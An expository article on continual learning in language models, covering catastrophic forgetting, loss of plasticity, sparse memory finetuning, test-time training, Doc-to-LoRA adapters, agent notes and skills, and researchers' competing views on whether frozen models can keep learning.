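A network with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights are (1, 0). In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. The network outputs 1, since 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 0, but the network outputs 1.

Gradient training on task B changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. Both inputs are 1, so both weights fall by the same amount, and training stops when each has fallen by 0.5. The new weights, (0.5, −0.5), give the right answer to task B, but the answer to task A is now 0.5, half of what it should be. Training included no examples of task A, so the measured error did not include this mistake.

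This is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first described in 1989. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) solve them both. The forgetting happened because gradient training found the nearest weights that solve task B, which required changing a weight that task A depends on.

Forgetting can be severe in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%.

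### Replay, penalties and restricted updates

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. If the small network trains on task B, then on task A again, and keeps alternating, its answer to task A after each round on task B is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and its weights approach (1, −1). Replay works well, but Lin and colleagues object that a model has to rehearse more and more examples as it gains experience. Current models have also been through several stages of training, all of which would need rehearsing. The extreme case is to retrain the whole model whenever new data arrives. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues call this practice unsustainable in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*.

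Another approach adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known version, estimates each weight's importance from how strongly the old answers depend on it. In the small network, the answer to task A depends on w₁ and not at all on w₂, so the quantity to minimise becomes

½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½λ(w₁ − 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are zero only at (1, −1), so training ends there. In a large network, most weights matter at least a little to many tasks, so the penalty has to trade new learning against old. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports that EWC and a similar method still forgot substantially when a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time.

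A training program can also update only some of the weights, which is called a sparse update. In the example, if only w₂ can change, it falls by 1 and training ends at (1, −1). A projected update gets the same result by removing the part of the gradient, (1, 1), that points along task A's input, (1, 0). The remainder, (0, 1), is perpendicular to that input, so changing the weights in that direction can't affect the answer to task A.

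The example also shows limits of these methods. Two weights can satisfy only two independent requirements, so a third task might leave no way to change the weights without disturbing the earlier tasks. And if the right answer to task A changes from 1 to 0, the network has to unlearn the old answer. A method that protects all earlier knowledge would stop a model from correcting outdated facts.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

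A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of tasks, using ImageNet photographs and problems in which a program learns from rewards. With standard training methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network. This happened across many variations of the network and the training algorithm.

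A network can lose plasticity when the nonlinear function in a layer makes some units output zero for every input. Suppose a unit computes x − 3 and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. If every input lies between 0 and 2, the unit always outputs zero. A slightly different weight would still give zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient training can't change the unit's weights. As more units end up in this state, the network has fewer left to learn with.

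Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backprop, is ordinary gradient training that also keeps adding units with new random weights. Richard Sutton, one of the researchers, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that a network's initial random weights provide varied features to build on, and that training gradually uses up this variety.

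Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure combines continual backprop with a separate, learned step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change with each new example. In the small network, if w₁ changed a tenth as fast as w₂, training on task B would leave the answer to task A at 0.91 instead of 0.5.

Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, doubts that these algorithms would work on an existing model. The algorithms learn the step sizes along with the knowledge, so developers would have to train a new model from scratch. Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within a couple of years, so the solution is still a research plan for models of this size.

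### Storing new facts in separate slots

Lin and colleagues looked for a sparse update that would work in a language model. They replaced one feedforward layer in the middle of the model with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. For each token, the layer reads only the slots that best match it, 32 for each of its four heads. The model then learns a fact as follows:

1. The program runs 64 paraphrases of the fact through the model and counts how often each slot is read.
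2. It gives each slot a score, which is the slot's share of those reads multiplied by log(1001/(n + 1)). Here n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also used the slot.
3. It takes a gradient step on the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves every other weight unchanged.

If all 1,000 ordinary batches used a slot, its score is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the slot stays unchanged even if the new fact uses it heavily. If none of them used it, the multiplier is about 6.9. Each step changes about 512,000 of the memory's roughly one billion numbers.

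After the model was taught 1,000 facts, its score on general questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. It learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. The scoring rule helped reduce forgetting. When Lin and colleagues chose the same number of slots by read counts alone, the model learned about as much but forgot more. Part of the advantage came from a simpler optimizer, which reduced forgetting further for this method but not for the others.

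A loss of 11% is still too much for a model that learns indefinitely. If every further thousand facts lowered the score by the same proportion, it would fall by more than two thirds after 10,000. The experiments also tested only factual recall, and a skill may be harder to fit into a few hundred slots than a fact.

The original model had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding such layers to already-trained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning taught the models little and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning.

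### Changing the weights while reading

Test-time training updates a model's weights as the model reads. It needs no labelled examples, because each token in the text is the correct answer to the model's preceding prediction. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) used a transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 or so tokens. After roughly every thousand tokens, a program takes one gradient step to reduce the prediction errors. The step changes only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network, and a second, fixed feedforward layer beside each of them preserves earlier knowledge. The model then reads the next stretch with the new weights.

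This works poorly from ordinary starting weights. In a small test with attention removed, it did only slightly better than a network with no memory of earlier tokens. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights for the purpose. In the simplest version, with one update per token, the weights change by

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where ℓₜ is the error in predicting token t. Ordinary training would choose starting weights W₀ that keep the errors low if the weights never changed. This training instead chooses W₀ so that the errors stay low while the updates take place. In the small test, the resulting network did almost as well as one with full attention.

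A larger version with 3 billion weights predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer with full attention, even at 128,000 tokens, and was 2.7 times faster at that length. But it retrieved a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Its 8,000-token window covers about 6% of the text, so the model probably found the passkey only when it was still in the window. The result at 64,000 tokens fits this explanation: the window covers an eighth of the text, and the model succeeded 13% of the time. The weight updates evidently kept information that helps predict a text in general, but not a detail mentioned once.

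*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a version of test-time training for existing models. *Select-TTT* (2026) sets out the procedure, which changes only the last matrix of a feedforward block. For each chunk of text, the model computes its output with the current matrix, and the program then updates the matrix for the next chunk. The architecture needs no additions because the matrix is already part of it.

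*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose parts learn at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feedforward weights stay fixed after training. The paper's design instead uses a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different intervals, such as every 512 or every 2,000 tokens. At the end of its interval, each block changes by the sum of the gradients from the tokens it processed. Fast blocks adapt quickly but also overwrite earlier information quickly, though slower blocks may still hold it. Hope, the full architecture, combines this chain with a module that learns how to update itself.

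They tested the chain on existing Llama 3 models, converted by training on a further 15 billion tokens. In one test, the model learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, its translations became almost as poor as without the material. With three added update speeds, it translated nearly as well as a model using ordinary in-context learning on each language separately.

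They also trained Hope from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights. At that size it averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a transformer. But it was worse at retrieving details. It found a number hidden in a 16,000-token text 78% of the time, while a transformer found it 94% of the time.

Learning in the weights can be temporary. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns is lost once the context is removed. A system could save the changed weights instead of resetting them, but then each new text could damage what the model learned from earlier ones.

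### Turning a document into an adapter

Another way to make a document's content last is context distillation. Two copies of a model answer the same questions, but only one has the document in its prompt. Gradient training then adjusts the other copy until its answers match. This takes from about 40 seconds to many minutes per document in the tests by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, who work mainly at the company Sakana AI. Their method replaces the separate training runs with a hypernetwork, the kind of network that SEMI uses to produce adapters:

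1. The frozen language model reads the document once, and the hypernetwork receives the vectors from each of its layers.
2. The hypernetwork produces a LoRA adapter in a single pass. For a long document, it produces one for each chunk and combines them.
3. The software attaches the adapter, and the model answers questions without the document in its prompt.

Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork, which has 309 million weights, on millions of texts. For each text, it produces an adapter that makes the model answer as if that text were in its prompt. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Producing the adapter took less than a second. On a sample of 100 passages, the model with the adapter reached 86.6% of its score with the passage in the prompt, while ordinary context distillation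 with 100 generated questions per passage reached 65.0% and took over ten minutes per passage.

The method also worked on texts longer than those used in training. In a simplified test, the researchers trained the hypernetwork on passages of at most 256 tokens. It could then store a number hidden among 40,000 tokens with almost perfect accuracy, even though the language model itself can read only about 8,000 tokens at a time.

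Charakorn and colleagues then used the same approach to give a text-only model information about pictures. A vision-language model processed each photograph, and the hypernetwork turned that model's internal vectors into an adapter for the text-only model. With the adapter, the text-only model chose the correct category from ten options 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, although the hypernetwork had been trained only on text. As with the connections described earlier, the method relied on another network that had already learned to interpret pictures.

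However, the adapter loses some of the document's content, as the SQuAD score shows. Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that it may make the model assume every later question is about the document.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This is easier than answering questions, because the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every step. The work is at an early stage, and the next step is to fine-tune the hypernetwork on real tasks.

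### Which methods work with existing models

| Method | What it needs | Can developers add it to a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A memory layer | Yes, according to later work; the original model had the layer from the start |
| End-to-end test-time training | Starting weights trained for later updates | No; Tandon and colleagues trained for it from the start |
| In-place test-time training | An ordinary feedforward matrix | Yes |
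| Blocks with different update speeds | A chain of feedforward blocks | Yes, with further training (15 billion tokens for Llama 3) |
| Full Hope architecture | New modules in place of attention and feedforward layers | No; Behrouz and colleagues trained it from scratch |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A separate hypernetwork trained for that model | Yes, and the original weights stay frozen |
| Learned step sizes with continual backprop | Step sizes learned together with the weights | Probably not, according to Javed |

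Once developers have set up one of these methods, a program can store new information in the weights without people retraining the network each time, which contradicts the argument against self-extending AI. The evidence is weaker for difficult new skills because most of these experiments test recall, text prediction or translation.

### How the methods compare when the world changes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model, two of which change only the prompt, on the same series of tasks. All the main comparisons use Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

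In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. GEPA, a program that rewrites the model's instructions, raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. The most stable method was self-distillation, a kind of fine-tuning that also pulls the model's answers towards those of its previous version. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

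The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that had stayed the same. Self-distillation struggled to learn the new facts, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call the failure to update old beliefs "catastrophic memorizing". GEPA learned the most new facts but reached only 0.24, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each question and strengthens those with above-average rewards, struck the best balance between learning new facts and retaining old ones. However, its gain on the changed facts averaged only 1.6 percentage points, and none of the methods came close to keeping the model up to date.

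GRPO did worse when the signal was noisy. In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO's accuracy fell, probably because luck determined many of its rewards. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, but this is weak evidence of learning because few future years remained by the end, and its accuracy on past years stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

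The methods that compress context barely changed the results in these three tests, except for one method that did fairly well on the annual reports. In-place test-time training had little chance to accumulate anything, because the researchers reset its weights after every input.

A fourth test involved chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight model completed no chains longer than one step. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model, it completed 40% of three-step chains but 6.7% of ten-step chains. Together, the results suggest that a continually learning system would need several kinds of update and some way to choose between them. The ranking could differ for larger models or for models that reason before answering.

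### Using the context to aim the updates

In-context learning may also help reduce forgetting in the weights. Chan presented results on this idea in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. If a model can infer from its context which task it is doing, training can direct the weight changes more precisely.

Adding a third input to the two-weight network shows how this could work. The input is 0 in task A and 1 in task B, and its weight starts at 0. Training on task B then spreads the correction over three weights, so each falls by 0.33, and the answer to task A drops to 0.67 instead of 0.5. If the task B signal is 2 instead of 1, the third weight takes a larger share of the correction, and the answer to task A drops only to 0.83. *Context Channel Capacity* reports a similar pattern in its digit tests, where methods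 with a strong signal about the current task had no forgetting.

In-context learning can also suffer from interference, as the test with Manchu and Kalamang showed. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves for a simplified model that tasks in the same context interfere with each other, especially if they are similar. More examples reduce random errors but don't remove the interference.

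### What deployed products do

Widely used chatbots don't appear to update their weights from conversations. Sutton says in the Sequoia Capital interview that a language model's weights never change while it talks to people. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise finds no leading model that updates its weights this way. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude store summaries of earlier conversations and insert them into the prompt, without changing the weights.

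Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, is a partial exception. Javed believes the company pools data from many users of its Tab autocomplete model into a single update, and does something similar with its Composer model. Updating on a large, varied batch causes less forgetting than updating on a single example. But one user can't efficiently teach the model something specific this way, because their data is mixed with everyone else's.

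Javed considers the algorithms the remaining obstacle, but there are also practical difficulties, including cost. A server normally handles many users' requests together because the requests all use the same weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that personal weights would make this much less efficient. Updates during use also require extra computation. Storage depends on how much of the model changes. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so personal copies for a million users would take 16 petabytes. Adapters a thousandth the size of the model would take 16 terabytes. The essay therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates that many people share, or models that companies pay to keep up to date on their own documents and code.

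Training shared weights on users' messages creates a privacy risk, because the model might reveal something from one person's messages to another user. Giving each user separate weights would reduce that risk but wouldn't make deletion easier. Removing a message's effect from weights that have changed many times since is much harder than deleting a stored note.

Developers also have to check a model that keeps changing. Chan notes that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, fixed model. If each user's model learns separately, tests of the original become less and less informative about the versions people are using. Developers could test every update before release if updates were occasional and shared by all users, but not if the weights changed every thousand tokens.

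## Whether long contexts, notes and tools can replace learning in the weights

Training a model while it is in use still tends to damage what it already knows, so developers mostly store new lessons outside the weights, in notes, documents and programs that a frozen model can read or run. Some AI researchers consider this a stopgap, while others think it could do most of what learning in the weights would do.

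### How a frozen model keeps what it learns

In the usual arrangement, described in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an agent working on a long task may collect several novels' worth of text in its context. Before it finishes, it writes a few short notes, often called memories, such as a note that the company prefers to communicate in German. The software includes these notes in every later prompt. The agent also writes longer documentation, which stays on disk until a later session opens it. A note can give just a document's location, which takes up little of the context window.

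If the context fills up during a task, the model writes a summary and the software replaces the earlier text with it. The model loses anything the summary leaves out. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI progress, complained in 2025 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for making it.

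Retrieval lets a system store far more than its context window can hold. An embedding model turns each stored passage into a vector in advance. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too, finds the passages with the most similar vectors, and adds them to the prompt. The model can use a stored passage only if this search finds it. Researchers at Meta introduced this method in 2020, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

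A system can also save programs. An early example was Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game *Minecraft*. It used the language model GPT-4, without changing the model's weights, to write a short program for each task, such as making a pickaxe, and to revise it when the game returned an error. Voyager saved each working program in a library with a description, and retrieved it when a similar task came up. New programs could call old ones. Voyager collected about 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and without the library its progress levelled off.

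Anthropic gave this idea a standard format in October 2025 with Agent Skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and sometimes programs. Only the skill's name and a short description are in the prompt, and the model opens the folder when a task needs it.

### An unknown file format

Suppose a user gives an agent a day's file from a temperature logger and asks for the highest reading. The format appears nowhere in the model's training data, but the user adds that the logger's display showed 21.50 °C when the recording began. The agent could proceed like this:

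1. It prints the file's size, 8,648 bytes, and the first few dozen bytes in hexadecimal. After eight bytes that look like a header, a pattern repeats every six bytes.
2. The first four bytes of each group, read as a number, increase by 60 from one group to the next. They are probably times in seconds, with one reading a minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, and 8 + 1,440 × 6 = 8,648, which matches the file size.
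3. The other two bytes in the first group are 66 and 08, which are 102 and 8 in decimal. If the second byte counts 256s, the value is 102 + 8 × 256 = 2,150. In hundredths of a degree, that is the 21.50 on the display.
4. The agent writes a program that converts the file to a table, checks that the table has 1,440 rows, and finds the highest reading. It saves the program, along with a note to run it on files of this type.

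The next time a file arrives, a new session reads the note, runs the program and answers without working out the format again.

The program fails when the temperature drops below 0 °C. Two-byte numbers commonly represent negative values by counting down from 65,536, so the logger stores −1.00 °C as 65,436, and the program reports 654.36 °C. An agent that checks its results can correct the program and save the new version. Otherwise, the saved program will keep making the same error.

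The system has gained an ability, but the model's weights haven't changed. The model decoded the format using reasoning it was already capable of. The new knowledge is in the saved program, which the computer applies exactly to all 1,440 readings. A weaker model that could never have decoded the format could still run the program. If someone deleted the program, the original model would have to decode the format again.

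This works because a few rules describe the format completely. Nobody can write down comparable rules for recognising a bird species from its call, so an agent with a new kind of recording might have to train an encoder or a classifier. It could also write and run a program to do that training, but the learning would then happen in another network's weights.

### Gains and failures of agent memory

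In the text games that Li and colleagues invented, models improved much more when the record of earlier rounds stayed in the prompt. But the models played each game at most ten times, so the result shows little about notes accumulated over months.

Better ways of reading stored text also help. A reader's comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning* summarises a paper on recursive language models, which keep a long input outside the context as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the input, reads selected parts, and can call itself on smaller pieces. With GPT-5, this method greatly improved results on long-context tasks at about the same median cost, but took several times as long. It helped even when the whole input could fit in the context window.

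More memory does not guarantee better decisions. The research group Epoch AI cites Vending Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. The models sometimes began making bad decisions and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Users also find that a model can keep returning to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so they start a new conversation without them.

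Notes can mislead a model in a similar way. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that ChatGPT has saved many irrelevant memories, and that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up a note from the start of its context when the note has nothing to do with the question. Writing a useful note is difficult because the model has to distinguish what it knows from its weights from what it learned in the current context, and predict how a new session will respond given only the note.

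The essay suggests training models to write notes that help with later tasks. After the model finished a task, a fresh copy would receive its notes and attempt other tasks, and the training program would reward the original for the combined performance, minus a penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the first, but about 10% would be quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The proposal is untested. Developers would have to change the weights in advance, but the model could then write and use new notes without further training.

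### How much experience fits in a context

Epoch AI estimated how much working experience different context windows could hold. A recording of a computer screen at two frames per second, with 250 tokens per frame, uses 500 tokens a second. Text is much more compact. Epoch AI estimates that what a person reads and thinks at work in a day comes to roughly 100,000 tokens. These rates give the following figures:

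| Context window | Screen recording | Text of a person's reading and thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 231 days without a break | 274 years |

The screen-recording figures are for recording 24 hours a day. At 40 hours a week, ten billion tokens would cover more than two and a half years of work. The text figures apply only if someone can put the relevant experience into words.

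Epoch AI also found that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a window of one million tokens would reach ten billion in under three years. Commercial products have not kept up. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take about 2 million tokens in 2024, and in January 2026 the publication Transformer reported that the longest windows at several companies were still 1 to 2 million. Cost is one reason. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro but did not release it because it was too expensive to run.

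Notes can make a context window last much longer. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model with a million-token window that reserves half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that half lasts 500 days. By then, developers would probably have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and condense them. The essay concludes that a company could carry its lessons from one model to the next without updating weights during use.

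Notes also avoid the inefficiency of giving each user separate weights. Patel (2026) roughly estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when one set of weights generates more than 2,400 responses at once. Serving a single user from a fully separate set could use computing power more than a hundred times less efficiently. Small adapters would avoid much of this inefficiency.

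### Why Patel and Sutskever think notes are not enough

Patel compares an agent that relies on notes to a series of students learning the saxophone. The first student tries to play, fails, and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes, fails too, and adds to them. Patel argues that no text could enable a later student to play well on the first attempt, because the player's own brain has to accumulate experience at some point. On this view, many workplace skills are also learned more through practice than from instructions.

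Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher said this was a standard image-classification problem that one could easily train a network to solve. Patel argues that people don't need a separate training procedure for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. Jobs contain hundreds of such judgements, which differ between workplaces and from day to day.

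AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel also argues that this spending would be pointless if the models could soon learn these skills at work. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for skills specific to one company.

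Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, giving a model a longer record of its experience might help only a little, because the model would draw too few general lessons from it.

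The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has objected to the saxophone comparison, arguing that an AI system can pass on more than written advice. With enough attempts and the right equipment, he says, the system could write a program that makes a robot play the instrument, and every later session could run it. The temperature-logger program works the same way. The objection is strongest for skills that a program can capture, and weaker for judgements such as the biologist's, which the system would probably have to train a network to make.

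Epoch AI concedes that text summaries lose much of the detail of how people do a task, and suggests storing experience more compactly as the keys and values that a model's attention layers compute from a text. Software can save and reload these vectors, and a training procedure could condense months of experience into a small set of them. They would hold details that are hard to put into words and leave the model's weights unchanged, but the vectors themselves would still have to be learned.

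### Why Amodei and Lambert expect context to go a long way

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. In February 2026, he discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether continual learning was necessary at all. He argued that models with a million tokens of context are already very good at learning and adapting within it, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the engineering of running models on them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz's notes on the interview, reports that Amodei places in-context learning somewhere between short-term and long-term learning in people.

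The experiments described earlier support only part of this. Models can learn from long prompts, but Dou and colleagues found that the models solved fewer tasks as inputs grew longer. A context window that can hold a year of experience is useful only if the model can find and apply the relevant parts.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in a 2025 reply to Patel that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert thinks AI systems will keep learning, but differently from people. Hardly anyone gives a model the full record of their job in a form it can easily read. One model estimated that all of the newsletter's posts came to only about 500,000 tokens, which would have fitted into an existing context window, but Lambert had never tried putting them all in one. Lambert expected tools for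 managing such context to improve in 2026, and systems that seem to adapt rapidly to follow in 2027.

Lambert thinks more context might be enough for many jobs that require learning, but that harder work, such as original research in biology, would need new skills that models have to learn through training. Lambert and Patel therefore disagree mainly about how much ordinary work depends on skills that a model can't learn from a well-organised record.

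### Lampinen's different diagnosis

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers spent too long on forgetting, which they studied in small networks trained on many tasks. Large models are trained in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous ones. Lampinen cites experiments in which larger and pretrained networks forgot less, partly because the weight changes for different tasks overlapped less. Other experiments found that a network's earlier layers often preserve knowledge that seems lost, so retraining the output layer can recover much of it.

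Not everyone agrees that larger language models forget less. Transformer mentions some evidence that they may forget more. Lin and colleagues measured severe forgetting, but their model was small by current standards, so their result doesn't settle the question.

Lampinen sees cumulative learning as the more serious gap. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they do not necessarily learn an unfamiliar subject as efficiently as that would suggest. They also have no general way to carry what they learn in one context into later ones.

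Lampinen considers two ways forward. The first is to combine existing methods, which may be enough. A system would write notes, retrieve them when needed, and periodically train their content into its weights. The second is to remove the sharp division between context and weights. The brain also has several memory systems, but they work over overlapping periods, from a fraction of a second to a lifetime. Lampinen also doubts that continual learning is strictly necessary for any particular goal, since a model can make a discovery even in a subject it learned inefficiently.

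### Byrnes's argument about fixed weights

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that no amount of context can reproduce what a learner gains by changing its weights over a long time. Byrnes's main example is a network that learns an Atari game from random starting weights. Suppose a transformer trains on a record of that network's moves as it improves, and developers then freeze the transformer. The argument runs as follows:

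1. The game-playing network improves over millions of steps because an update rule permanently changes its weights. It needs no expert to copy, and later learning builds on earlier learning.
2. The frozen transformer has to imitate this improvement using only its context and the intermediate results it computes from it.
3. A transformer with fixed weights can't in practice carry out a different large learning algorithm, with its own network and update rule, over millions of steps.
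4. The only practical way to find out what the learner would become is to run those steps and actually change some weights.

A frozen model may therefore imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because its training data contains text by people at both stages. But it could not imitate someone spending years developing a field that is absent from the data. Byrnes believes that a frozen model given a textbook from a wildly unfamiliar science could not understand, criticise and extend it.

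The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The theorems in the section on computation show that a fixed transformer can, in principle, run any program, including a learning algorithm, if it writes out enough steps. Byrnes replies that allowing thousands of forward passes with written reasoning changes nothing, and a rough calculation supports this in practice. To simulate training a small network with a million weights, the transformer would have to write at least a million tokens per update. A million updates would take at least 10¹² tokens, or more than 300 years at 100 tokens a second.

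A frozen model might still achieve the same improvement by a shorter method. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the learning histories of game-playing agents and reported that the frozen transformers then improved at new tasks within their context. Byrnes is reluctant to take this result at face value. Even if the result holds, the tasks were far simpler than developing a new science.

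One reader asked Byrnes whether an agent that saves a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up later is learning continually. Byrnes said this was not "real" continual learning in the intended sense, which requires new ways of understanding the world as well as new information, but did not object to others using the term. The reader replied that such a database could eventually hold the practical knowledge of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. They disagree partly about the definition and partly about a factual question, whether a frozen model could write those textbooks and then build on them.

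Another reader proposed that a model learn what it can in context, generate training data from it, train a new model on that data, and repeat. Byrnes accepts that such a system might work, but says the learning would come from the program that runs the training. So if its third premise is right, Byrnes's argument shows only that a model whose weights stay fixed can't extend itself indefinitely through context alone. A system that can start a training program isn't subject to that limit. Byrnes also says the argument does not rule out language models reaching superintelligence.

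### What would settle the dispute

A direct test would give three copies of a model the same year of experience in one job. The first would start afresh every day, the second would keep notes and programs, and the third would also train on the record of its work. If Patel is right, the second copy should level off while the third continues to improve. If Amodei and Lambert are right, the two should perform similarly in most jobs. If Lambert is right, better software for organising the record should also improve the second copy's performance with no change to the model.

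Researchers could test Lampinen's diagnosis by measuring whether a system needs fewer examples to learn its tenth unfamiliar subject than its first. Byrnes's prediction would be wrong if a frozen model could read the textbook of an invented science and add substantial results that depend on its new concepts. Dou and colleagues took a small step toward this second test by using invented documents, but their tasks mostly required applying the documents rather than extending them.

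Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Patel still treated it as a future development in predictions from August 2026.

Patel has nevertheless changed position on what the gap implies. In December 2025, Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years, and found it "super implausible" that automated AI researchers without a child's basic learning abilities could solve the problem sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects models to automate AI research soon and, as a result, AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

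Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Patel says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do a video editor's job. Patel now thinks models can advance AI research despite this weakness, because many of its results are easy to measure, such as how well a new model predicts unseen text.

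Lambert remains more cautious about where this leads. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), Lambert considers it reasonable to expect that much pretraining research will be automated within two to three years, but doubts that this will make models "dramatically different in nature". Patel considers models' inability to learn a more serious problem than Lambert does, but now expects AI to overcome it sooner.

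## Writing abilities into the weights without training

Gradient training is the usual way to store a new ability in a network's weights, but a program can also calculate new weights and write them in directly. In November 2026, researchers reported that language models can edit other networks this way, and called the practice weight-space programming. In most of their experiments, the edited model improved at something it could already do. In a few, it gained an ability it had previously lacked even with help in its prompt.

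### Earlier methods of editing weights

Researchers had been editing weights by calculation for years. The last matrix of a transformer's feedforward block, W, turns an internal vector h into an output Wh. A tiny version might be

W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]]

with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The input (1, 0) gives the first column, (2, 0), and the input (0, 1) gives the second, (1, 3). To make (1, 0) produce (5, 1) instead, an editor replaces the first column, and the output for (0, 1) stays the same. ROME and MEMIT, methods that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 and 2023, use a similar calculation to insert facts into language models. The input vector represents the subject of the fact, and the output carries the new information. Real input vectors overlap, so these methods also use statistics of ordinary inputs to limit the damage to other facts.

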